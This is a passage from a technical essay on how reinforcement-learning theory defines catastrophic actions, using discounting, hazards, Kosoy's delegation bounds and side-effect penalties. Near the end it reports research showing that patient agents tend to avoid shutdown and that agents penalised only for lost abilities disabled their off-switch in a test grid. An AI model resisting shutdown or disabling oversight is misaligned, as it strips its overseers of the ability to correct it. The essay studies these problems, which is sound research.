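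Plotting the loss against the interest rate preserves all this information, but the curves for two losses can cross, so there is no longer a single ranking. For example, a ruined machine with ε = 10^(−6) causes a greater loss than permanent wear of one per cent at every horizon up to about 100 million steps, although only the wear has order −1.

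## What if disaster threatens at every step, or is certain in the end?

If disaster can happen at any step until the agent reaches safety, every wasted step is catastrophic in Kosoy's sense, however small the risk per step. If disaster will eventually happen whatever the agent does, no action is catastrophic in that sense, even one that destroys everything immediately.

### When delay is catastrophic

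Suppose the machine has a leaking valve and, at each step, has probability δ of exploding and being ruined. Closing the valve takes one step, always works and removes the danger for good. The machine earns 1 per step throughout, unless it is ruined. If the operator closes the valve now, the gain is 1. If the operator waits one step, the expected best gain falls to 1−δ. Waiting therefore causes an expected loss of δγ/(1−γ), the same as wear of δ per step.

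If reaching safety takes k steps and the danger lasts throughout, the best gain is (1−δ)^k, and each wasted step multiplies that gain by another 1−δ.

This is awkward for the theorem in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, which requires that the advisor never take a catastrophic action. Consider an advisor who closes the valve with probability one half at each step and otherwise waits. With δ at one in a million, the machine's total chance of exploding is only about one in a million, but the advisor still fails the condition, as does one who smashes the machine. While the danger lasts, an advisor meets the condition only by taking the best possible route to safety.

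Kosoy raised this objection herself in *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*. Her example of a looming catastrophe is an unfriendly AI that somebody might build at any time. She wanted guarantees for an AI that can avert catastrophes its human operator can't avert alone, but a theorem that assumes the operator already responds perfectly doesn't cover that case.

### A weaker demand on the advisor

Kosoy's remedy begins by dividing the states into three kinds. In a dangerous state, a catastrophe is approaching. In a safe state, the agent has averted it. In a corrupt state, something has compromised the advisor or the agent's inputs, so the agent can no longer rely on the advice or the rewards, as she explains in a comment on the post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*.

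She then judges the advisor in an idealised environment that differs from the real one only in dangerous states. There, the real environment behaves like the idealised one with probability 1−δ at each step, and may do anything at all with probability δ. For the leaking valve, the idealised machine never explodes. The advisor gets the same latitude and may do anything with probability δ per step in a dangerous state. The rest of the time, the advisor must meet three conditions in the idealised environment:

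- It never enters a corrupt state, and never leaves a safe state for a dangerous one.
- It never lowers the long-run reward that the best policy could still obtain after reaching safety.
- It takes the best policy's action with probability greater than ε.

The hesitant advisor now qualifies, because waiting costs nothing in the long run if the machine can't explode.

In safe states the advisor must still avoid every catastrophic action. Kosoy considers this condition reasonably realistic. Roughly, it means that the agent can bring about some arrangement of the world that the advisor would endorse, and in which the advisor could handle any catastrophe that threatens. The arrangement might even involve the agent building successors and destroying itself, in which case the condition holds trivially because later actions have no effect.

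The agent's guarantee depends on the mitigation time τ̄, the expected number of steps that the best policy needs to get from danger to safety in the idealised environment. With T = 1/(1−γ) for the horizon, the agent's normalised regret is at most a constant times

δ τ̄^(1/4) T^(3/4).

This simplified bound applies when the horizon is much longer than both the mitigation time and 1/δ, the average time before disaster strikes an agent that stays in danger.

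The proof first removes the background risk. Without it, a delegating agent's ordinary, unnormalised regret is at most of order τ̄^(1/4) T^(3/4), much as in the original theorem. Kosoy applies this result to artificial rewards that give 1 per step in safety and at most one half in danger. Each extra step in danger adds at least one half to the regret, so the regret bound also limits the number of extra steps. When she restores the risk, each of those steps has a chance δ of disaster, which gives the product above. The τ̄ steps that even the best policy needs add a further risk of about δτ̄, which is small by comparison.

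For a fixed δ, this bound gets worse as the agent becomes more patient, so it is useful only if δ shrinks faster than T^(−3/4) as the horizon T grows. With a horizon of 100 million steps, a mitigation time of 16 and a δ of one in ten million, the bound is 20 per cent, ignoring the constant, while an agent that ignored the danger would lose about 91 per cent of the attainable value. If δ is one in a million instead, the bound is 200 per cent, so it guarantees nothing.

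Kosoy has therefore given up the original test, which fixes the environment and lets γ approach 1. Under that test, the hesitant advisor's delays still have order −1. The new theorem instead varies the danger and the horizon together, and the modeller must decide beforehand which states are dangerous. A follow-up, *More Precise Regret Bound for DRL*, shows how the bound depends on the number of hypotheses and on ε, but only for the setting without background danger.

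### A password against the clock

Kosoy illustrates the theorem with what amounts to a password problem. The agent has to enter a secret string of n binary digits. At each step it can add a 0, add a 1 or delete the last digit, and disaster strikes with probability δ. Once the string has n digits, pressing either digit key submits it. The right string brings permanent safety, and a wrong one brings disaster. The reward is 1 per step until disaster strikes and 0 ever after. (Formally, Kosoy puts the disaster state among the safe states, since no further danger follows it, and the example has no corrupt states.)

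The advisor can recognise the password but can't find it. While the string is incomplete, the advisor presses one of the three keys at random at each step. Once the string is complete, the advisor submits it with probability ε if it is right and δ if it is wrong, and otherwise deletes a digit. Under the original definition, two of the three keys are catastrophic at every incomplete string, because only one brings the agent closer to submitting the password. The advisor is acceptable under the new definition.

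The agent has a fixed number N of hypotheses, each with its own password. Kosoy lets δ shrink like n^(−5) and 1−γ like n^(−6). The mitigation time is n, so the bound on regret is of order

n^(−5) × n^(1/4) × n^(18/4) = n^(−1/4).

| | Chance of disaster as n grows |
|---|---|
| Best policy, which knows the password | O(n^(−4)) |
| Delegating agent | O(n^(−1/4)) |
| Advisor alone | tends to 1 |

The advisor fails because it needs on the order of 2^n steps to find the right string. For n = 40, that is about a trillion steps, while disaster strikes after about 100 million steps on average. The agent needs the advisor's judgement only for the few candidates on its list.

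The guarantee improves very slowly as n grows. Even if the constant were 1, it would allow a 40 per cent chance of disaster at n = 40 and still allow 10 per cent at n = 10,000, with a horizon of about 10^24 steps. The slow rate comes from Kosoy's general method of proof rather than from the difficulty of the problem. An agent could type out each candidate in turn, let the advisor decide once whether to submit it, and start again if none succeeds. A round takes about 2nN steps and the agent needs about 1/ε rounds, so its chance of disaster is of order n^(−4), like the best policy's.

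She relates the example to the "approval-directed agent" of Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, where the string is a plan that the advisor may or may not approve. In her comment on the other post, she suggests a softer condition. If the advisor loses long-term value only very slowly, so does any policy whose behaviour stays statistically close to the advisor's. For example, if a policy makes no course of events more than ten times as likely as the advisor does, its chance of disaster is at most ten times the advisor's.

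### When the end is certain

Now suppose that no action can remove the danger. At the end of every step, whatever the operator does and whatever state the machine is in, the factory closes for good with probability h. Closure is an absorbing state that earns 0. A working machine then has the value

1/(1 − γ(1−h)) = (1+ρ)/(ρ+h),

which tends to 1/h as ρ goes to 0. The hazard acts exactly like a second discount factor of 1−h. Shwartz (2021), in *Death and Discounting*, states the general equivalence between discounting and a random, finite lifetime.

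Every policy now ends in closure and therefore has a gain of 0 from every state. No action can lower the best gain, so none is catastrophic. This is a special case of the earlier result for weakly communicating MDPs, with closure as the only recurrent state. The table gives the loss from each of the five mishaps as γ approaches 1, with c = 5, L = 10, δ = 0.01 for the wear, and a hazard of 0.001.

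| Mishap | Cost without the hazard | Order | Cost with the hazard | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postponement | tends to 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Scratch | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Breakdown | 10 | 0 | 9.96 | 0 |
| Wear | grows like 0.01/(1−γ) | −1 | 10 | 0 |
| Ruin | grows like 1/(1−γ) | −1 | 1,000 | 0 |

All five losses have order 0, and their sizes are the same as those without a hazard at γ = 0.999. The losses can now be ranked only by size, not by growth. An agent that maximises value still has good reason to avoid ruin, since the loss from ruin is a hundred times the loss from wear. But a scratch of 1,001 would be worse than ruin at every discount factor close enough to 1.

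Learning guarantees fare worse than the ranking. Normalised value now tends to 0 for every policy, so normalised regret does too. With h at one in a million and an interest rate of 10^(−8), the best normalised value is about 0.0099. An agent that destroys the machine at the first step therefore has a normalised regret below 0.01, and a theorem that guarantees regret of at most 0.01 doesn't rule it out. An advisor who is only required to avoid catastrophic actions is also allowed to destroy the machine.

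The formula resembles the one for a ruined machine that restarts with probability ε, where the loss from ruin is 1/(ρ+ε). Here, the loss is (1−h)/(ρ+h) if the careless step still earns its income. The two losses are nearly equal when ε and h are small and equal, although the first is limited because the machine restarts and the second because disaster would eventually have struck anyway.

### Removing the risk for good

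Philosophers have studied the same model with humanity in place of the machine. David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, considers a world in which each century is worth v and carries a constant risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1−r)/r, which is the loss from ruin when each step is a century. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century, and at 0.1 per cent it is worth 999 times as much. Removing the risk for the present century alone is worth v, whatever r is, because it saves humanity with probability r and the future it saves is worth v/r.

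Reducing the risk by a fraction f in every century is worth fv/((1−f)r), where v is the value of one century and r is the risk per century. If r is 20 per cent, a 90 per cent reduction is worth 45 centuries and a 99 per cent reduction is worth 495. Eliminating the risk permanently would have infinite value, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could achieve this.

Lowering a permanent hazard from h to any smaller positive number brings a benefit of order 0, while lowering it to exactly zero brings a benefit of order −1. Something in a dangerous world can therefore count as a catastrophe only if the hazard can be removed entirely. If the operator can remove it, as with the leaking valve, the best gain is positive, and both destroying the machine and delaying the removal are catastrophic again.

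The risk need not ever reach zero. *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* argues that no AI can be safe with probability 1 for its whole lifetime, because cosmic rays could, with some tiny probability, flip exactly the bits in its memory that would convince it to do harm. A reader replied that a positive probability at each moment needn't make the harm certain eventually, partly because an agent with more data would probably be harder to persuade. Suppose the hazard is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on. The chance of surviving for ever is then one half, so ruining the machine at the start is a loss of order −1. If the hazard at step t falls only like 1/(2t), disaster is certain eventually, but the chance of surviving t steps falls like t^(−1/2), so ruining the machine at the start is a loss of order −1/2. Such models need infinitely many states, because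 the machine's age is part of its state.

Uncertainty about the hazard also affects the expected loss from ruin. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, compares the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1 per cent a year for human extinction with fellow economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. If the two rates are 0.1 and 0.01 per cent and equally credible, the expected loss is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years' income, or 5,500. The lower rate accounts for most of this loss, which is the same as under a known hazard of about 0.018 per cent. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that the hazard is exactly zero, the expected gain is 0.01, and destroying the machine is catastrophic again.

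Even a small constant hazard is therefore a strong assumption. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* criticises a model in which extinction risk never falls below one in 10,000 per period. If a period is a year, the chance of surviving another million years is below one in 10^43, so the model comes close to assuming that no technologically advanced civilisation can last long.

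### Comparing only the survivors

One reply is to average the reward over only the runs that have not yet ended. With careful running, the gain conditional on survival is 1 for a working machine, 0.99 for a worn one and 0 for a ruined one in a factory that is still open. Wear and ruin would then be catastrophic again. In general, the calculation uses a quasi-stationary distribution, a distribution over the surviving states that stays the same from step to step, given survival. As *Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) explains, a process that starts from this distribution has the same chance of surviving each step.

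But this measure does not increase when the machine is more likely to survive. If a reckless setting doubles the machine's earnings to 2 per step and raises the hazard to one half, its conditional gain is twice that of careful running, but its expected total is 4, compared with 1,000 for careful running at a hazard of 0.001. Conditioning is also hard in practice. In *Optimal control of conditioned processes with feedback controls*, Achdou, Laurière and Lions (2019) minimise a cost conditional on not having left a given region, and they note that this is difficult because the probability of the condition decays with time. At a hazard of 0.001, only about one run in 22,000 lasts 10,000 steps.

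Champagnat and Claisse (2016), in *On the link between infinite horizon control and quasi-stationary distributions*, find a limit that takes survival into account. They study populations that are certain to die out, such as an endangered species whose manager can influence births and deaths. They give later rewards increasing weight instead of discounting them. As the growth rate of the weights approaches the lowest attainable extinction rate, the value of the best policy grows without bound. The leading term of that value depends only on policies with the lowest extinction rate, and among those it is larger for policies with high reward conditional on survival, adjusted for how well the starting population is placed to survive. *A variational formula for risk-sensitive reward* (2015) treats the comparison of extinction rates on its own, as the problem of finding the policy under which a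 finite controlled chain leaves a set of states most slowly.

For the machine, this means giving a reward t steps ahead a weight of g^t, where g rises towards 1/(1−h). The hazard and the growing weights then combine into a single factor g(1−h), which approaches 1 just as γ did without hazards, so all five mishaps return to their original orders.

The drawback is that the criterion gives survival extreme priority. A policy with even a slightly higher permanent hazard has a finite value in this limit, so it has no leading term. The criterion therefore prefers a machine that earns 0.01 per step at a hazard of 0.001 to one that earns 1 per step at a hazard of 0.001001, although their expected total earnings are 10 and 999 respectively.

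A similar problem arises in planning towards a definite goal when every plan risks a dead end, a state from which the goal is unreachable. If dead ends have infinite cost, every plan has infinite expected cost. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) therefore proposes first maximising the probability of reaching the goal and then minimising the cost. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a variant that also counts the costs of failed attempts, up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable.

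If the machine has to run for 100 steps to complete an order, with a hazard of 0.001 per step, careful running succeeds with probability 0.905. Destroying the machine reduces this to 0, as we would want. But a ten-step breakdown reduces it to 0.896, so the breakdown is also a loss of the first priority. The same is true of any delay, as with the leaking valve.

### A horizon shorter than the expected lifetime

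A modeller can also choose a horizon much shorter than 1/h instead of taking the limit. ρ is then much larger than h, and the hazard hardly matters. If h is one in a million and the horizon is 10,000 steps, the loss from ruin is about 9,901, compared with 10,000 without the hazard. Over a range of such horizons, the five mishaps therefore keep nearly the same ranking as they had without a hazard.

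The horizon must also be long enough for permanent losses to outweigh temporary ones, and no horizon below 1/h may be long enough. For the faulty machine, the long overhaul is better than slight permanent wear only at horizons above about ten million steps. If h is greater than about one in ten million, the combined discount factor γ(1−h) never gets high enough, and accepting the wear is better at every γ. With steps of one minute, this happens if the factory is expected to close within about 19 years. Its owner would then be right to skip the overhaul, since the factory probably won't stay open long enough to recover the cost.

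## Does the ranking track how bad and how irreversible a harm is?

The order of a loss shows whether the loss ever ends, but not how large it is, whether anyone can undo the change that caused it, or whether the agent did damage or only missed an opportunity. Other measures account for these, but each has its own failures.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) offers a benchmark for ordinary judgements of harm. Bostrom calls a disaster endurable if the people it strikes can recover or cope, and terminal if it kills them or permanently and drastically reduces their quality of life. He judges severity separately from scope, so a genocide is terminal for the group it targets even though humanity survives. Bostrom and Kosoy both require the worst harms to be permanent, but Bostrom also requires them to be large.

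### Enormous losses that end

In the earlier example of a brick in the face, suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step and the blow immediately reduces its reward by 50. At γ = 0.99, that loss is about half of the total discounted reward the agent could have earned, and at γ = 0.9999 it is half a per cent.

The same happens with mass death. Suppose the reward each year is the average welfare of a country's living inhabitants, which is normally 1. An epidemic kills half of them, and average welfare falls to 0.2 for ten years, then returns to 1. As γ approaches 1, the loss tends to 8, so it has order 0. The loss would still tend to 8 if the epidemic killed 99 per cent of the population and the survivors' welfare followed the same path. A permanent fall in average welfare of 0.0001 has order −1, and it outweighs the epidemic at horizons above about 80,000 years.

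This result is partly due to the choice of reward, because an average over the living leaves out the dead. If the reward is total welfare and the population never grows back, the epidemic's loss has order −1. If the population returns steadily to its former size over a century, the loss is about 29 normal years' welfare, which again has order 0. A separate penalty for each death would increase that loss without changing its order.

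Bostrom would call this epidemic endurable for humanity but terminal for each person it kills. Kosoy's definition gives the same result for humanity but not for the victims. Even in a model of a single victim's life, no loss can have order −1, because the victim would eventually die anyway.

A fixed damage threshold takes size into account by counting any loss above a certain amount as catastrophic. Suppose the threshold is 5. If it applies to the damage in a single step, only the brick exceeds it, because the epidemic causes a loss of 0.8 a year and ruining a machine causes a loss of 1 per step. If it applies to the total discounted loss, all three exceed it at γ = 0.99. But a permanent loss of 0.0001 per step also exceeds it once γ is raised enough to make the horizon longer than 50,000 steps. A threshold on the total loss is therefore useful only if the modeller also fixes the horizon.

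A threshold can also apply to an agent's overall performance. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) report that Cross and colleagues call performance ν-catastrophic if its value is ν or less. Marklund and colleagues object that ν has no connection to any reference value, such as how well things were going before the agent arrived.

### Tiny losses that never end

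Suppose a museum has ten vases, and each brings in 0.1 per step while intact. Breaking one vase lowers the museum's gain from 1 to 0.9, and breaking all ten lowers it to 0. Both losses have order −1, so both are catastrophic by Kosoy's definition. Losing a vase that brought in a billionth per step would also be catastrophic by that definition, but Bostrom's account would not count such a small loss as terminal.

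*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes the same fault in unreachability, an older penalty for irreversible actions. Unreachability measures how hard it is for the agent to get back to a baseline state, such as the museum with all its vases intact. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred, so an agent that has to break one has no reason to spare the others.

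They propose relative reachability instead. It measures how much less reachable each state has become than it would have been from the baseline, and averages these reductions over all states. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) generalises this to attainable utility, which measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn each of several auxiliary rewards. The table applies these measures to the museum, with one auxiliary reward for each intact vase.

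| Measure | One vase broken | All ten broken |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the loss | −1 | −1 |
| Fall in the best gain | 0.1 | 1 |
| Unreachability of the intact collection | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability, without discounting | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| Change in attainable utility, normalised | 0.1 | 1 |

The relative reachability penalty increases with the damage, but very unevenly. Each of the ten vases can be intact or broken, so an agent that starts with all of them intact can reach 1,024 arrangements. Once it breaks one vase, it can reach only 512. The first vase therefore accounts for just over half of the maximum penalty. The measure also gives every state equal weight, so breaking a jam jar counts as much as breaking a Ming vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that human feedback could supply better weights.

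The measures were tested in a small grid where an agent has to push a box out of its way. The shorter route to the goal pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be retrieved, while the longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. Both pushes are irreversible in the strict sense, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The agent always took the shorter route with the unreachability penalty, but almost always took the longer one with relative reachability or attainable utility.

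Marklund and colleagues grade harm by a different scale. Its upper end is the baseline value B, which people would obtain if nobody deployed the agent. Its lower end is the orthogonal value O, the value of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what people want. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ B − η(B − O).

A robot that knocks over a vase pushes V slightly below B, which is harmful but not catastrophic. At η = 1, the agent has undone all the benefits that people had built up or could expect.

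O is the sequence of states with the shortest computer description among those independent of people's preferences. In the building game Minecraft, for example, a program can describe a world of random blocks in 12 symbols, but would need far more to describe a city that a player has spent months building. O is used as the lower end, instead of the worst possible outcome, because the usual worry about AI is that it will pursue an unrelated goal, not that it will be malicious. A world of random blocks is terrible for the player, but still better than a city designed to horrify them.

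An earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), let the analyst choose a safety threshold within a range. The top is the best performance of a policy that contains no information about the world or people's wishes. The bottom is slightly above the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal very competently. For a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software, the top is the value of the grid as people run it now.

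The graded scale handles tiny permanent losses well, because it gives them a low degree. If O is 0, breaking one of the ten vases is 0.1-catastrophic. But when the agent is very patient, the scale gives enormous temporary losses a low degree too. If B and O differ by a fixed amount per step, the gap between them grows like 1/(1−γ), so the degree of any finite loss tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. For the epidemic, with B at 1 per year and O at 0, the degree is 0.52 at γ = 0.9, 0.08 at γ = 0.99 and 0.008 at γ = 0.999.

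### Irreversible changes that cost nothing

The machine's move to an equally profitable factory is irreversible, but it causes no loss of any order. Ordinary judgement mostly agrees with Kosoy's definition here. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A rule against all irreversible actions would forbid this, however much people wanted the omelette.

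But people often want to be able to go back even when they see nothing wrong with where they are going, because they may be mistaken about it. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) builds this caution into its definition of safety. An agent explores an environment it doesn't fully know, and its operator recalls it at a random time. The exploration policy is safe at level p if some return policy would then bring the agent back to its home state with probability at least p. For example, a novice follows such a policy by flying a model helicopter low enough to land it at any moment.

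By this standard, the move to the other factory is unsafe at every level above zero, although it loses nothing. The standard also permits some very harmful actions, since a policy that is safe at a level of 0.8 may carry a 20 per cent risk of permanent ruin. The standard sets no deadline for the return, so a ruined machine with a one-in-a-trillion chance of restarting at each step counts as certain to return. In a communicating MDP with known transition probabilities, every policy is safe at every level, and no action is catastrophic in Kosoy's sense.

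Moldovan and Abbeel also show that safety can't always be a property of individual actions. In one of their examples, two policies begin with the same action in the same state. One has an 80 per cent chance of return, while the other is certain to end in a state with no exit. Kosoy can classify single actions only because she assumes that the agent behaves optimally afterwards.

In a second example, an agent has two equally credible maps, each showing a different route back from a certain place. The agent knows that a route back exists but not which one it is, so going there is unsafe. In a third example, a policy that is unsafe under the agent's actual beliefs looks safe in a single model that averages the environments the agent considers possible.

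Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, but which also rules out some safe policies. They used their method to explore grids of up to 50 by 100 squares. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) provides similar guarantees that the agent can return, with less computation, for deterministic environments, and tests its method on a rover that explores an unknown map.

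Economists have a different reason for keeping options open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, consider land that people can develop but can't restore. Suppose a wild valley is worth 1 per year forever. A dam there would be worth either 0 or 2 per year forever, with equal probability, and a survey next year will show which. Building the dam now is worth 1 per year on average, the same as leaving the valley alone. But an owner who waits for the survey can build if the dam is worth 2 and keep the valley if it isn't, which is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 per year on average from then on. Building now gives up that extra 0.5 per year, even though the owner doesn't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher call the value of waiting for such information quasi-option value.

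Kosoy's definition gives the same answer if the MDP includes the survey. The best gain is 1.5 before the owner decides and 1 after building, so building now is catastrophic. If the modeller leaves out the survey and replaces the dam's uncertain benefit with its average, building appears not to reduce the best gain. The definition can therefore identify harmless irreversible changes only if the model includes what people may later learn.

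The owner can calculate quasi-option value only if they have probabilities for the survey's possible results, and the value of waiting is zero if no information is coming. Waiting can also be the irreversible choice, as it is for the operator who leaves a valve leaking.

### Missed opportunities

Kosoy's definition treats a missed one-time improvement like permanent damage. Suppose one operator carelessly wears down a machine so that it earns 0.9 per step instead of 1. Another operator, whose machine already earns 0.9, ignores a single offer of a free upgrade to 1. Most people would say only the first operator damaged anything.

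Bostrom's account is closer to Kosoy's here. He counts a permanent and sufficiently drastic failure to develop humanity's potential as an existential risk, even if humans survive.

To separate harm from forgone benefit, one has to compare the outcome with something other than the best the agent could have done. Krakovna and colleagues examine three such baselines:

- The starting state. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that relative reachability penalises for departures from the starting state takes the dish off the belt.
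- The state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. Here the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have broken it. It collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without it.
- The state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at this one step. This is the stepwise inaction baseline of Turner and colleagues, and it avoids both problems.

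With the stepwise baseline, inaction never incurs a penalty, so an operator does harm by wearing out the machine but not by ignoring the upgrade.

This baseline is a poor one when doing nothing would be disastrous. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving there would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) conclude in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that researchers must first find safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control.

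Lindner and colleagues also describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase. The agent should close the door behind it. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent once for opening the door, by the same amount whether or not the agent then closes it. Baselines that reward closing the door also reward putting the rescued vase back on the belt, so the researchers regard the problem as unsolved.

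The leaking valve is a harder case. In the method of Turner and colleagues, attainable utility preservation, the penalty for action a in state s is

Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|,

where Q_i is the highest discounted value the agent can attain for auxiliary reward i after that action. The agent divides this sum by a scale, multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts the result from its ordinary reward. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the machine runs. Before scaling, the penalty for closing the valve is then exactly the loss that closing it now prevents, δγ/(1−γ), where δ is the chance of an explosion at each step. After scaling it is only about λδ, too little to deter a patient agent at ordinary weights, but it still counts against the right action.

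*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates benefit from harm by defining an action's utility as its outcome minus β times a harm rate, which compares the action with a reference action. For a patient with an early-stage disease, the action might be surgery and the reference a less invasive treatment. In the machine example, whether ignoring the upgrade counts as harm depends on the reference the modeller chooses. If the reference is to leave the machine alone, ignoring the upgrade carries no harm, although its lower earnings still reduce its utility. If the reference is to accept the upgrade, ignoring it can count as harm.

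The baseline value of Marklund and colleagues includes the improvements people would make without the agent. Blocking that progress therefore counts as harm, but withholding a benefit that only the agent could provide does not. In their main example, on a 48 by 48 grid with γ = 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8. About 4.1 of this comes from the good state that people have already reached, and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that froze the world in its present state would obtain 4.1, which is 0.47-catastrophic.

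### How the reward function decides what is catastrophic

Two MDPs can have the same states, actions and transition probabilities but differ in which actions are catastrophic. Suppose an agent has to choose once between two doors. The left door leads to one room that the agent can never leave. The right door leads to a hall where it can pick one of nine such rooms. Each room gives a fixed reward per step.

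Going left is catastrophic if any of the nine rooms has a higher reward than the left one, and going right is catastrophic if the left room has the highest reward. If the ten rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, going left is catastrophic with probability 90 per cent and going right with probability 10 per cent, even though the two choices are equally irreversible.

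Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a more general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The result compares all the ways of shuffling any given assignment of rewards among the states. If the agent can settle permanently in several states, at least as many shuffles favour settling elsewhere as favour settling in any particular one. In the video game Pac-Man, a Blackwell optimal agent therefore tends to avoid dying, even under reward functions that look nothing like the game's score. But a reward for looking at the "game over" screen would make death the best outcome.

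They draw the same conclusion about shutdown, which ends an agent's access to every other state. For most reward functions, switching off a very patient agent causes a loss of order −1, as measured by the agent's own reward function. If the designers gave the agent the wrong reward function, that loss may harm nobody and the shutdown may prevent a real catastrophe.

Attainable utility preservation is meant for designers who may have chosen the wrong reward. An agent that can still pursue many different rewards can probably still pursue the right one after its designers correct it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested the method in five small grids, where the agent's reward did not depend on the side effects. A version that planned with a perfect model achieved the best outcome in all five, while relative reachability failed in two. The auxiliary rewards were random, and as few as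 five were enough for a version that learned without a model. In the grid with the box, this model-free version did best at a γ of about 0.996 and worse closer to 1, because the auxiliary values became harder to learn.

The method penalises both gains and losses in ability because an agent that disables its off-switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty for losses alone doesn't discourage this. In the grid with an off-switch, versions that penalised only losses disabled it. Penalising gains also discourages useful changes, a drawback that not all later researchers have accepted. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative effects.

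Another criticism, from *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), is that the method protects the wrong party. The method preserves the agent's own options, so an agent could keep all of them open while closing off somebody else's. The paper instead requires each action to be acceptable for the person it affects, and lets the agent pursue its own objective only within that limit.

Lindner and colleagues argue that every measure of impact requires a value judgement. They imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because a high weight makes the system shut the plant down and a low one leaves the risk of toxic waste. Auxiliary rewards can encode which effects matter,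 but somebody has to specify them and can get them wrong, as with the original reward.

The weight λ is also hard to set safely. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of suitable weights can be very narrow, so a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps might skip it and go from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

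## Should any chance of a permanent loss outrank every finite loss?

As the discount factor γ approaches 1, any chance of a permanent loss eventually outweighs every certain one-off loss. This follows from treating all times alike and judging a risk by its expected loss. An agent with a fixed discount factor avoids this ranking, but only by giving permanent losses a finite weight that depends on the discount factor.

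### One chance in a billion

Suppose an operator can accept a one-off loss of C to remove a probability p that the machine will lose δ per step forever. Declining loses pδ/(1−γ) in expectation, so accepting the one-off loss is better once 1−γ is below pδ/C.

With p = 10^(−9), δ = 0.001 and C = 10^6, this happens once 1−γ is below 10^(−18), a billionth of the crossing point for wear that is certain. If a step is a second, the agent's horizon must exceed about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. The operator gives up a million steps' income to raise expected earnings by 10^(−12) per step, and refusing this trade is catastrophic by Kosoy's definition.

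A chance of permanent loss takes priority only over losses that eventually stop. If precautions reduce the machine's reward by 0.01 per step forever, they also lower its gain by 0.01, so the operator should take them only if they prevent an expected fall in gain of more than 0.01.

### Giving up continuity

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if to maximise the expected value of a single number, called utility. The axioms concern lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability:

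- Completeness: a person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The sensitive criteria violate continuity, which requires that when A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be careful running, B a scratch and C ruin. A mixture that gives careful running with probability α and ruin otherwise has a gain of α, while the scratch leaves the gain at 1. The mixture is worse than the scratch whenever α is below 1 and better when α is 1, so no mixture is equally good.

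The other three axioms hold for lotteries over the stationary policies of a finite MDP, because each coefficient of a lottery's series is the expected value of the policies' coefficients. Hausner proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy these three axioms ranks lotteries by comparing lists of utilities lexicographically, instead of comparing single utilities. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, restate his theorem and extend it to MDPs. For the sensitive criteria, the list consists of the gain, the bias and the later coefficients. Within each entry, the agent still maximises expected value, so a one-in-ten chance of a scratch of 50 is as bad as a certain scratch of 5.

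Hausner's theorem also specifies which changes to the list preserve the ranking: multiplying an entry by a positive number, or adding to it any multiple of an earlier entry. The factor 1+ρ in the series for discounted value makes the second kind of change by adding the gain to the bias and the bias to y₁. But adding a nonzero multiple of the bias to the gain could change the ranking, because no amount of bias makes up for a lower gain.

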